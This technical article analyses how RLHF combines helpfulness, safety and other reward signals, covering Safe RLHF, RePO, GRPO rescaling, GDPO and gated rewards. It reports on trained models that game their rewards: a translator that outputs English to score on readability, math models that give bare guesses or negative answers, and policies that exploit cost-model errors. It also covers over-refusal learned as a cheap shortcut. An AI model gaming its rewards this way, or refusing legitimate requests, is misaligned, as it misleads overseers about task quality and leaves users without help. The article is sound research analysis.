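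The policy update divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, which keeps the size of the update steady as the multiplier $\lambda$ grows. Helpfulness and cost each get half the weight when $\lambda$ is 1, and helpfulness gets a tenth when $\lambda$ is 9. Dai and colleagues also update the logarithm of the multiplier, so the multiplier stays above zero.

The starting model was Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. It went through three rounds. In each round, the team collected new responses and labels, retrained the reward and cost models, and trained the policy again. Before the second and third rounds, the team attacked the current model and added the successful attacks to the prompts. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round. In the other two it was −3, which left a margin for error.

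On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% for the model after round three. When people compared responses directly, the round-three model's rating on the Elo scale used in chess was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. Under the standard Elo formula, these gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with Alpaca. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

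These are large improvements on both measures, but they reflect the whole process, including new attack prompts and fresh labels. Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with fixed weights on the cost of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The low weights favoured helpfulness over safety, and the high ones did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but fell short of Safe RLHF.

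Seven weights is a reasonable number to test, though the best weight could lie between 2 and 5. Changing the weight during training may also help, since a policy that starts out harmful needs a stronger penalty than one that has become safe. In round three, the model was already safe enough that training mostly preserved its harmlessness and focused on helpfulness.

The attacks on the intermediate models revealed a failure consistent with adding two scores together. When a researcher asked the first-round model about the ideal murder weapon, it declined to answer but then discussed which weapons would be suitable. Dai and colleagues regard such partly harmful refusals as an intermediate stage in improving helpfulness and harmlessness together. By round three, the model refused the same request without discussing weapons.

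### What an average can hide

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. That was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, which is a much weaker requirement.

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts, and ninety responses have a cost of −1 while the other ten have a cost of +9. The average cost is 0, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though a tenth of its responses are harmful. A stricter limit can have the same problem. If the ninety safe responses have a cost of −5 and the ten harmful ones have a cost of +15, the average is −3, which would satisfy the limit used in the later rounds of Safe RLHF.

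Aggregation can also fail when the policy offsets harmful answers by being more cautious on other prompts. Replacing a safe answer with an overcautious refusal may lower the cost from −1 to −5 without making anyone safer, and the average then allows more harm elsewhere. A model trained this way could refuse too much and still give dangerous answers.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They demonstrated it by starting with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average therefore did not make the model any safer.

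Targets have the same weakness. An intent score of 0.48 means that 48% of the utterances matched the human's purpose, and the policy could reach that score by matching nearly all questions and hardly any other kind of utterance. This may be tolerable for conversational style, but harm is different because a very safe answer to one user does not help another who receives instructions for self-harm.

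### Limits that look beyond the average

Peng and colleagues changed the penalty so that safe responses no longer offset harmful ones. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost with its positive part:

$$r(x,y) - \lambda \max\big(c(x,y),\,0\big)$$

In the example with ninety responses at −1 and ten at +9, the average penalty before weighting is 0.9 instead of 0, and it reaches 0 only when no response has a positive cost. Unlike a true Lagrange multiplier, the weight $\lambda$ never falls, and it rises whenever the batch contains a harmful response, up to a maximum set by the developer.

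The next table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. The average cost and the share of responses within the limit come from the cost model used in training. GPT-4 judged responses to a partly different set of prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Cost of zero or less | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
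| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF shows the weakness of relying on an average. Its average cost was almost 7 points below zero, yet nearly a quarter of its responses had costs above zero. RePO cut that share to under a tenth. Reward-model scores for helpfulness rose slightly on both models under RePO, while Safe RLHF lowered them. The Llama comparison is cleaner because the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca had already been released by Dai and colleagues.

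The average costs suggest that RePO's responses did not crowd just under the limit, as they can with a gate, even though RePO gives no reward for lowering a cost that is already below zero. This is probably because the cost model sorts responses into two fairly distinct groups, so a response that stops being harmful tends to get a cost well below zero.

If the cost model wrongly gives positive costs to some harmless answers, a weight that never falls will keep rising until it reaches its maximum, even when nothing harmful remains. The developer's choice of maximum then matters as much as the choice of a fixed weight would. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that limits on individual responses make training brittle, because it then depends on the single worst violation. It instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. In the example with an average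 of exactly 0, that penalty would be zero, so the ten harmful responses would go unpunished.

A model may also meet the limit by chance, because the developer measures its average cost on a limited number of prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this by splitting the prompts in two. Training uses one part to produce a candidate model. A test uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on the model's true cost that should hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the bound is over the limit, the method returns "no solution found" instead of a model.

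This rules out lucky passes but can still allow a minority of harmful responses. Suppose 90% of responses have a cost of −1.5 and 10% have a cost of +9, for an average of −0.45. Under a standard approximation, the 95% upper bound on the average is about +0.07 with 100 test prompts, so the model fails. With 1,000 prompts, the estimate of the average is more precise, so the bound falls to about −0.29 and the model passes, even though 10% of its responses are still harmful.

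*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the limit to the whole distribution of costs. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), requires that the policy's share of responses above each cost level be no larger than a reference policy's. If every response from the reference had a cost of 0, the model with ten responses at +9 would fail, because 10% of its responses have a cost above 5 and none of the reference's do. The developer can also give extra weight to the worst part of the distribution, such as the average cost of the worst 10% of responses. The strength of the guarantee depends on the reference. About half of Alpaca's responses were harmful, so a policy could be at least as safe as Alpaca at every cost level and still be unfit for release.

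Meta's approach, described in *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), replaces the multiplier with a "mixture of judges", a set of programs and language models that each check a response for one kind of violation. In mathematics a judge checks that the answer is correct, and in ordinary chat that the model has not refused a harmless request. Responses that fail any check go into a negative group, and the rest go into a positive group. Training makes high-reward responses in the positive group more likely and, in two of the three versions, makes those in the negative group less likely. The judges act much like a gate, except that the policy can still learn what to avoid from failed responses.

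Xu and colleagues also give each kind of prompt its own judges, reward model and training settings, so a weight that suits ordinary chat does not have to suit dangerous requests. They tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with five tasks, including safety, mathematics and coding. It beat PPO by 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, and by 5% on HumanEval, a coding test. PPO's coding scores dropped sharply after a certain number of steps, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking, while scores under their method kept improving.

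This is some of the best evidence that thresholds can prevent gaming in a large model, but it does not show that thresholds work better than a sum of the same signals. The judges added information that a reward model lacks, such as whether a solution is correct, and were meant to catch hacks such as wrong solutions that the reward model scores highly. The separate treatment of tasks may also have contributed. Yes-or-no judges are useful to developers because they avoid the problem of averages, provided that someone has anticipated the hack and written a judge for it.

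### What theory guarantees

The swings in the multiplier can be a serious problem because developers release only the last policy, while classical results for Lagrangian training guarantee that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the best solution. Averaging the parameters of large neural networks does not reproduce the policies' average behaviour.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a game in which one player changes $x$ to raise $xy$ and the other changes $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both players update at the same time, each responds to the other's previous position, and they spiral away from the solution. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from it grows by about 0.5% per round, which makes it about 12 times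 as large after 500 rounds. The policy and the multiplier in Safe RLHF interact in a similar way, although the KL penalty steadies them. Instability also occurs in practice. One of Moskovitz and colleagues' long runs failed to hold its METEOR target, and a Lagrangian method failed in a 2026 comparison of ways to combine rewards.

The proposed remedy, called an optimistic update, anticipates the next move. If $g_t$ is the latest measured violation, the multiplier responds to

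$$2g_t - g_{t-1}$$

instead of $g_t$. If the average cost was 2.0 over the limit in the previous batch and is 1.5 over it now, the multiplier reacts as though the excess were 1.0. It slows down before the policy reaches the limit, which reduces the overshoot.

Li, Ju and Shroff prove that each update of this kind shrinks the policy's distance from the best solution by at least a constant factor. The proof assumes that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, that the scores are bounded, and that the starting model gives every possible response at least some minimum probability. It also assumes that the policy can take any form. For a policy with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, they prove only that the last policy ends up within some distance of the best solution. That distance depends on the errors in each update and on the minimum probability. Any particular long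 response has a tiny probability, so the distance could be very large for a real language model.

They trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. To make the standard method unstable, they deliberately chose a large step size for the multiplier (0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF). The optimistic version met the safety limit and kept a competitive helpfulness score, while safety got worse under the standard version. This shows that the optimistic version works when instability is severe, but not how much it would help with more careful settings.

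The theorem's guarantee also covers only the average, so individual responses can still violate the safety requirement. In a small example from the paper, one of two possible responses is useful but violates the requirement, and the other is safe but useless. The limit on the average allows the violating response 30% of the time. The standard method kept oscillating around this figure, while the optimistic method settled on it, so even the successful policy violates the requirement in 30% of its responses.

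More fundamentally, all these guarantees apply only to the cost model's scores. The cost models in Safe RLHF misclassified between 4% and 15% of test responses, and reinforcement learning tends to find the errors that increase reward. A policy that finds harmful answers the cost model scores as safe can meet a limit on the average, on each response or on the whole distribution, and can also pass a high-confidence test. Dai and colleagues warn that prolonged training against the same reward and cost models easily leads to reward hacking. They compared models from different stages of each run, partly with human ratings, and chose one that had trained enough without being overoptimized. They did the same for the fixed-weight runs, so the constraint had not removed the need for this check.

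## How training rescales the signals, and why the easiest one can win

The combining rules and limits determine what reward a response gets. Many training algorithms rescale that reward before using it, which can change how much each signal counts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, can erase differences that the developers wanted to reward and magnify others that they tried to keep small.

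### How GRPO scores a response

A reward of 0.6 is a good result on a prompt where the policy usually earns 0.2, and a poor one where it usually earns 0.9. Researchers call the gap between a response's reward and the policy's usual reward the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO estimates the usual reward with a separate network, the critic. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, explain that GRPO saves memory by dropping the critic and comparing several responses to the same prompt. For response $i$ in a group, the advantage is

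$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the response's reward, $\bar{r}$ the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. If one of four responses to a mathematics problem is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The correct response gets an advantage of 1.5 and the others get −0.5.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the reward's scale, so the advantages would be the same if the correct response earned 100 points instead of 1. This is convenient with a single reward model, whose scale is arbitrary.

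When every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with a yes-or-no safety reward. In half of the groups of eight, every response was unsafe. If a policy responds safely with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ responses contains both safe and unsafe ones is

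$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If the policy has a 5% chance of responding safely to a prompt, only about a third of groups of eight responses contain both safe and unsafe ones. GRPO therefore gives the least safety training on the prompts where the policy is most reliably unsafe.

### What adding the signals first throws away

The usual way to combine several signals is to add them up and apply GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows what this loses, using an example with two yes-or-no signals and two responses per prompt. The table compares GRPO on the total with rescaling each signal separately and then adding the results.

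| Totals of the two responses | Advantages from the total | Advantages from separate signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

Going from satisfying neither signal to satisfying both is a bigger improvement than going from satisfying neither to satisfying only one. GRPO on the total reward treats the two improvements as equal, because it divides the difference in reward by the standard deviation, which doubles when the difference does.

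Adding the signals before rescaling them also favours whichever signal varies most within a group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, with many responses and uncorrelated signals, the correlation between a signal and the final advantage is the signal's standard deviation divided by that of the total. In their simulation, the two signals have standard deviations of 1 and 5, so the total's is about 5.1. Their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, and the policy learns almost entirely from the second signal, even though both have the same weight.

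They saw the effect when they trained small models to translate English into Japanese with one score for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more. Under GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters began to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. When it was asked to translate a sentence into easily readable Japanese, it returned a simpler English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. On the whole test set, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A language model acting as judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. Part of the problem was that the readability score was flawed, because it gave high marks to English text. The accuracy score did fall, but it had too little influence on the total to stop the model from exploiting that flaw.

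### Rescaling each signal separately

The remedy in both papers is to calculate an advantage for each signal before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{r_{ik} - \bar{r}_k}{s_k}$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is the score of response $i$ on signal $k$, $\bar{r}_k$ and $s_k$ are that signal's average and standard deviation in the group, and $w_k$ is its weight. MO-GRPO uses the sum directly with equal weights. GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so advantages don't grow as developers add signals. In the simulation with standard deviations of 1 and 5, each signal now has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage.

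With MO-GRPO, the Llama translator kept writing Japanese, and the judge preferred its translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time. Rescaling each reward separately therefore prevented the hack, but readability rose only to 0.69.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on models that call software tools, solve mathematics problems and write code. On the tool-calling test, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs after GDPO, compared with 30.2% after GRPO. On average, 80.7% of its responses were in the correct format after GDPO, compared with 76.3% after GRPO. The largest gains were on AIME, a set of hard competition mathematics problems, where one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

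| Model | Accuracy before | After GRPO | After GDPO | Over the limit before | After GRPO | After GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but none of the models regained its original accuracy. Separate rescaling therefore reduced the accuracy lost to the length reward but didn't eliminate the loss. Some developers may still accept losing a few points of accuracy to get shorter answers.

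With both methods, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped, because keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, and violations clearly increased only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. GDPO then reached 57.7% on AIME, above the original model, with 12.3% of responses over the limit.

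Separate rescaling has also worked outside language models. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) used GDPO to train an image generator on faithfulness to the prompt and visual appeal. Training on either reward alone slightly lowered the other score, but using both raised faithfulness by 10.5% and appeal by 3.5%.

GDPO does not preserve every difference between signals. Suppose two of three responses satisfy only the first signal and the third satisfies only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three responses an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does the same, because the first two responses each get 0.58 from the first signal and −0.58 from the second, while the third gets −1.15 and 1.15. Liu and colleagues present this as a case where GDPO still provides a training signal, but that is true only if the weights are unequal.

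Giving each signal the same influence can also be a mistake. If the safety scores in a group all lie between 0.98 and 0.99, rescaling each signal separately makes that range count as much as a range from 0.2 to 0.9 in helpfulness. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used correctness, safety and compliance rewards with mismatched scales for a medical model at Alibaba. They rescaled each reward by fixed reference statistics instead of the current group's, which should keep a signal that hardly varies from gaining too much influence.

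After rescaling, the safety signal is still added to the others. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) criticizes GDPO because an unsafe response can get a positive total advantage if it does well enough on the other signals. For example, if only one response in a group of eight is unsafe, it gets −2.47 for safety. If it is also the only one to meet each of two other goals, it gets 2.47 for each. Its total is then positive, so training makes it more likely.

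### Why a shortcut can earn more than an honest attempt

The AIME results suggest that the difference in difficulty between two signals matters, as well as their scale. Li and colleagues, whose gated reward for correct and short answers avoided most of the accuracy loss, studied this in a simple mathematical model. The model has a primary signal, such as correctness, and a secondary one, such as brevity, and each is either satisfied or not. The policy chooses between a genuine attempt at the task, a shortcut aimed at the secondary signal, and a useless response that satisfies neither.

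The compatibility $\eta$ is the probability that a response satisfies both signals, and it is the same for the attempt and the shortcut. Otherwise, the shortcut always satisfies the secondary signal, while the attempt satisfies the primary signal with probability $\rho$. The table shows the outcomes for $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, with a reward equal to the average of the two signals.

| Behaviour | Both | Primary only | Secondary only | Neither | Average reward |
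|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine attempt | 10% | 81% | 0% | 9% | 0.505 |
| Shortcut | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0.550 |

The attempt is correct 91% of the time and the shortcut only 10%, yet the shortcut earns more. In general, if $f$ is the combining rule and $f(1,0)$ is the reward for satisfying only the primary signal, the shortcut's lead is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{shortcut}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{attempt}] = (1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

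The first factor is the chance that a response does not satisfy both signals, the second is the chance that an attempt then fails, and the third is the reward lost when it does. With the numbers above, the lead is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045. It disappears only if every response satisfies both signals or the attempt never fails.

Li and colleagues prove that under these conditions GRPO ends with a policy that always takes the shortcut, whatever policy it starts from. The theorem covers every combining rule that treats the two signals as interchangeable, gives a higher reward for satisfying one signal than for satisfying none, and never gives a lower one for satisfying both. In one calculation, the policy began with 45% genuine attempts and 5% shortcuts. Genuine attempts became more common at first, since both behaviours scored higher than the useless response, but the shortcut reached 99% after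 about 10,000 updates. The proof follows the average update instead of the random ones in a real run, and it doesn't limit how long the shortcut takes to win, which in another case was a million updates.

The shortcut has the higher average reward, so this result doesn't depend on GRPO's rescaling. Whether choosing the shortcut counts as a failure depends on how much the developer values each signal. If the signals are worth $w_P$ and $w_A$ points to the developer, the attempt is the better behaviour when $\rho\,w_P > w_A$. A developer who values brevity as much as correctness should accept the shortcut, but for one who values correctness nine times as much, it is an aggregation failure.

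Putting those values into the reward as weights works in the model with an ordinary policy update, as long as the secondary weight is less than $\rho$ times the primary one. On difficult prompts, GRPO's rescaling can cancel the effect of the weights. Suppose the weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, and none of eight responses is correct but two are short. The short responses get a reward of 0.1 and the rest get 0, which GRPO rescales to advantages of 1.62 and −0.54. The advantages would be the same with a brevity weight of 0.001. In the researchers' calculations for signals that are never satisfied together, the shortcut won at every weight they tried, down to a thousandth of the primary weight, once $\rho$ was 0.2 or lower.

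*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found the same cancellation in language-model agents trained with an extra reward at each step. The rescaled signal was about equally strong across a tenfold range of weights for that reward, and training collapsed at every setting.

### Testing the shortcut on real models

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen and Llama models with correctness as the primary signal and four secondary signals. In mathematics, a response earned the secondary reward if it was under 200 tokens or, in separate runs, if its final answer was negative. In programming, the program had to run in under 60 milliseconds or exit in under 3 milliseconds. The 200-token and 60-millisecond rewards are compatible with correctness, because short correct solutions and fast correct programs exist. But only about 5% of the mathematics problems had negative answers, and no correct program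 finished within 3 milliseconds.

The next table gives pass@4, the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brief | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.0% | 14.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Plain average | 13.8% | 2.6% | 22.0% | 4.1% |
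| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 4.0% | 21.3% | 61.6% |
| Minimum | 14.2% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 5.1% |
| Lagrangian method | 14.0% | 3.5% | 22.2% | 4.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 2.1% |
| Gate | 45.3% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 63.2% |

The columns refer to Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. With the brevity reward, models trained on the plain average skipped the reasoning and printed a guess in about nine tokens. With the other reward, almost every final answer was negative. The original 4-billion-parameter model probably scored low because responses were limited to 512 tokens. Its responses averaged 497 tokens, so many must have been cut off.

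The optimizer followed the reward it was given, which was higher for the less accurate policy. On the larger model with the brevity reward, the policy trained on the plain average satisfied brevity every time but was correct 20.7% of the time, for an average reward of 0.60. The gated policy was correct 43.8% of the time but would have earned 0.57 under the same rule.

Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked in only one of the four settings. With negative answers, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 61.6%, close to the result for correctness alone, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell to 4.0%. Testing only the larger model would have missed this failure. In runs on the smaller model with secondary weights from 0.1 to 0.5, lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative. The difference between the two models fits the prediction that low weights fail where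 correct answers are rare, although model size could matter in other ways.

The theorem doesn't cover the minimum, because a response that satisfies only one of two yes-or-no signals gets zero reward. Multiplying the two signals would give the same result. With the brevity reward, training on the minimum still led to bare guesses, which were both short and correct 12.5% of the time on the smaller model and 20.5% on the larger. The gate reached 16.4% and 33.2%, so training on the minimum produced a worse solution to its own objective. This is probably because the minimum gives no reward for a long correct answer, so the policy isn't rewarded for learning to solve the problem before it learns to be brief.

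The Lagrangian method, adapted from constrained RLHF, required the secondary behaviour in at least half of the responses. The multiplier on brevity fell to zero within about 20 steps of meeting that target, and training continued on correctness alone, but the final models still gave nine-token answers. By the time the multiplier reached zero, the policy presumably produced so few full solutions that GRPO had little chance to reinforce them. This tested only one adaptation with one target, and constraining correctness instead of brevity might have worked better.

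Separate rescaling with MO-GRPO did no better than the plain average. The theorem doesn't cover this method, and in the mathematical model its result depended on compatibility. From the same starting policy with $\rho = 0.9$, it led to the shortcut when $\eta$ was 0.1 and to the genuine attempt when $\eta$ was 0.2. This dependence may help explain why separate rescaling did better in the NVIDIA experiments, where far more correct solutions could fit within the 4,000-token limit. Li and colleagues did not test GDPO, which also rescales across the batch.

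A version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation collapsed in all four settings. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, and with a weight of 1 the models learned almost nothing. The log-sigmoid combination performed like the plain average, but this was a poor test because GRPO gives exactly the same advantages for both methods when there are two yes-or-no signals.

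On programming tasks, the plain average produced fast but wrong programs. With the 60-millisecond reward, the larger Qwen model's pass@4 was 35.0% under the plain average, compared with 59.3% for correctness alone and 59.5% for the gate. With the 3-millisecond reward, the plain average gave 10.8% and the gate 58.5%.

Results on other models were mostly similar. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 92.6% when trained on correctness, 7.5% with negative answers added to a plain average, and 93.6% with the gate. Adding a brevity reward worked less well on Llama. Correctness on a single attempt was 76.6% without the brevity reward and 62.7% with both the reward and the gate. The Lagrangian method also stayed above 60%, so the gate had no clear lead.

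A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the plain average with negative answers stayed close to the correctness-only result for most of training, then collapsed to 4.4% correct. Checking only the first half of training would have made the combination look safe.

### The gate, and choosing what goes first

The gate avoids the collapse because the secondary reward counts only when the model also earns the primary one. In the mathematical model, a shortcut that satisfies only the secondary signal never has a positive advantage, and Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then ends with a policy that always makes the genuine attempt. This holds for any positive secondary weight, provided the attempt sometimes succeeds and the two signals don't always occur together. The weight also made fairly little difference in real training. Over a sixteenfold range of weights, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy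 with the gated brevity reward stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, compared with 31.0% for correctness alone and 11.9% for the plain average.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes how length penalties under GRPO can cause sudden drops in both length and accuracy, and recommends rewarding brevity only in correct answers. The NVIDIA experiments also supported this condition, so the evidence for it comes from more than one group.

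The gate needs a primary signal. Li and colleagues call their full method trust-anchored gating because it first chooses a signal to trust. They train a separate copy of the starting model on each signal alone for 300 steps and measure how far each copy has moved. The measure is a KL divergence per token:

$$\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi_0)}{\text{average response length}}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_k$ the copy trained on signal $k$. The signal that moves the model least becomes the primary one. The researchers then discard the copies and train the starting model on the gated reward.

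The idea is that shortcuts are usually rare in the starting model. In the simple model, a copy that has fully adopted one behaviour has a divergence from the starting model of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the behaviour's original probability. The divergence is 0.8 for a behaviour that appeared in 45% of the starting model's responses, and 6.9 for one that appeared in one in a thousand. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on brevity moved the policy by 4.18 per token and training on correctness moved it by 1.01. Correctness moved the policy least in every setting tested, by a factor of 2.8 to 23.

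The direction of the divergence matters because the new shortcut appears in the trained copy's responses, which the formula averages over, but almost never in the starting model's. When the divergence was averaged over the starting model's responses instead, brevity scored only 0.15 against 0.68 for correctness, so the method would have chosen brevity.

Small drift shows that a behaviour was already common, not that the developer wants it, as the researchers acknowledge. The right priority was obvious in their experiments, because they always judged success by correctness and added the secondary signals artificially. Nobody wants a mathematics model to prefer negative answers, though brevity and speed are realistic goals. All the rewards were also yes-or-no, whereas helpfulness and safety scores usually vary by degree. The experiments are strong evidence that summing rewards can ruin performance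 on a task when another signal is much easier to satisfy, but weaker evidence that drift can identify the right priority when it is less obvious.

### When the signals are helpfulness and safety

None of these runs used a safety reward, so applying their results to helpfulness and safety is an inference. Refusing is a plausible shortcut because it takes little skill and nearly always satisfies a safety grader, but whether the summed reward favours it depends on the prompt. On a harmless question, a good answer earns both rewards and a refusal earns only the safety reward, so the sum should favour answering. On a dangerous request, complying may be easier for a capable model than writing a careful refusal, so compliance may be the shortcut.

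The incentive to refuse is strongest on borderline prompts. Suppose a careful answer is safe half the time and helpful 40% of the time, while a refusal is always safe and never helpful. The summed reward averages 0.9 for the careful answer and 1.0 for the refusal. The policy may then learn to refuse before it has learned to answer safely, and as it stops answering, it loses the chance to improve its answers.

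A gate doesn't solve the problem, because neither goal comes first for every prompt. If safety is primary and the weight is 1, a refusal always earns 0.5, a safe and helpful answer earns 1 and an unsafe answer earns 0. The careful answer above then earns at most 0.45 on average, so the policy still learns to refuse. If helpfulness is primary, a dangerous but helpful answer earns 0.5 and a bare refusal earns nothing. Using drift to choose the primary goal might not help either, because a starting model that already refuses often may move very little when trained on safety alone. The method would then make safety primary for reasons unrelated to what users need. For OpenAI's GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues reduced the conflict by counting safe alternatives as a form of helpfulness, which changes what a refusal can earn.

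Some experiments with safety rewards support parts of this reasoning. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trained an image-and-text model on a sum of rewards for safety, helpfulness and asking few questions, minus a penalty for refusing harmless requests. When the weights on safety and over-refusal were nearly equal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The researchers made the safety weight much larger. An efficiency reward taken from earlier systems had also discouraged the model from asking clarifying questions when a request was risky.

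Other developers choose the signal by the type of prompt. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used a safety reward on harmful prompts and a task-completion reward on harmless and ambiguous ones, and multiplied whichever reward applied by a format check. This gave a better trade-off between safety and refusals than using one preference reward for every prompt. Like Llama 2's tags, though, the method depends on sorting prompts correctly.

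Chen and colleagues found that plain GRPO could cause over-refusal in some models but not others. On XSTest's safe prompts, refusals by an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 0.4% to 25.6%, while those by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed at 0.8%. Their method scored each response to a harmless prompt by the lower of its safety and usefulness scores. With this method, the DeepSeek model refused 0.4% of the safe prompts, and its harmful responses on StrongREJECT, a set of dangerous requests, fell from 54.0% to 0.6%. The method also trained on examples of safe responses and applied a KL penalty on harmless prompts, so these results can't be attributed to the separate reward alone.

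In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) first rewarded models for responding harmlessly to dangerous prompts and for not refusing other prompts. Helpfulness fell, because an answer that doesn't refuse can still be poor. Adding a helpfulness score on the other prompts recovered most of the loss in a Llama model but less of it in a Qwen model.

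## Whether separate signals make separate mistakes

The best argument for combining rewards is that a bad response has to get past all of them. If a helpfulness model overrates a confident but dangerous answer, the answer still has to get past the safety model. This works only if the rewards are combined by a rule that requires a good score on every signal, such as a gate or a minimum rather than a sum. The signals' mistakes must also be largely independent, so that a bad response that gets past one check is no more likely than other bad responses to get past the next.

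Suppose two checks each pass 5% of bad responses by mistake. If their errors are independent, only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of bad responses pass both. If the checks make exactly the same errors, 5% pass both and the second check adds nothing. In general, for an error rate of $p$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between the two checks' errors, the share that passes both is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

Even if only 0.25% of bad responses pass both checks, the chance that a search through 1,000 independent bad responses finds at least one that passes is $1 - 0.9975^{1000}$, or about 92%. The table shows how many responses give the same chance at other correlations. The three middle values are correlations researchers have measured between language-model judges.

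| Correlation between errors | Bad responses that pass both | Responses needed for a 92% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1,000 |
| 0.07 | 0.58% | 430 |
| 0.21 | 1.25% | 200 |
| 0.56 | 2.91% | 85 |
| 1 | 5% | 49 |

A second check makes the search about 20 times as long if the two checks' errors are independent, but only about four times as long if the errors have a correlation of 0.21. Training runs sample far more than 1,000 responses, and reinforcement learning makes any response that passes more likely to appear again.

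Multiplying the error rates also assumes that both checks can catch the fault. If the helpfulness model misses 5% of the wrong dates in harmless answers, the safety model will rightly pass those answers too, so the combined miss rate is still 5%.

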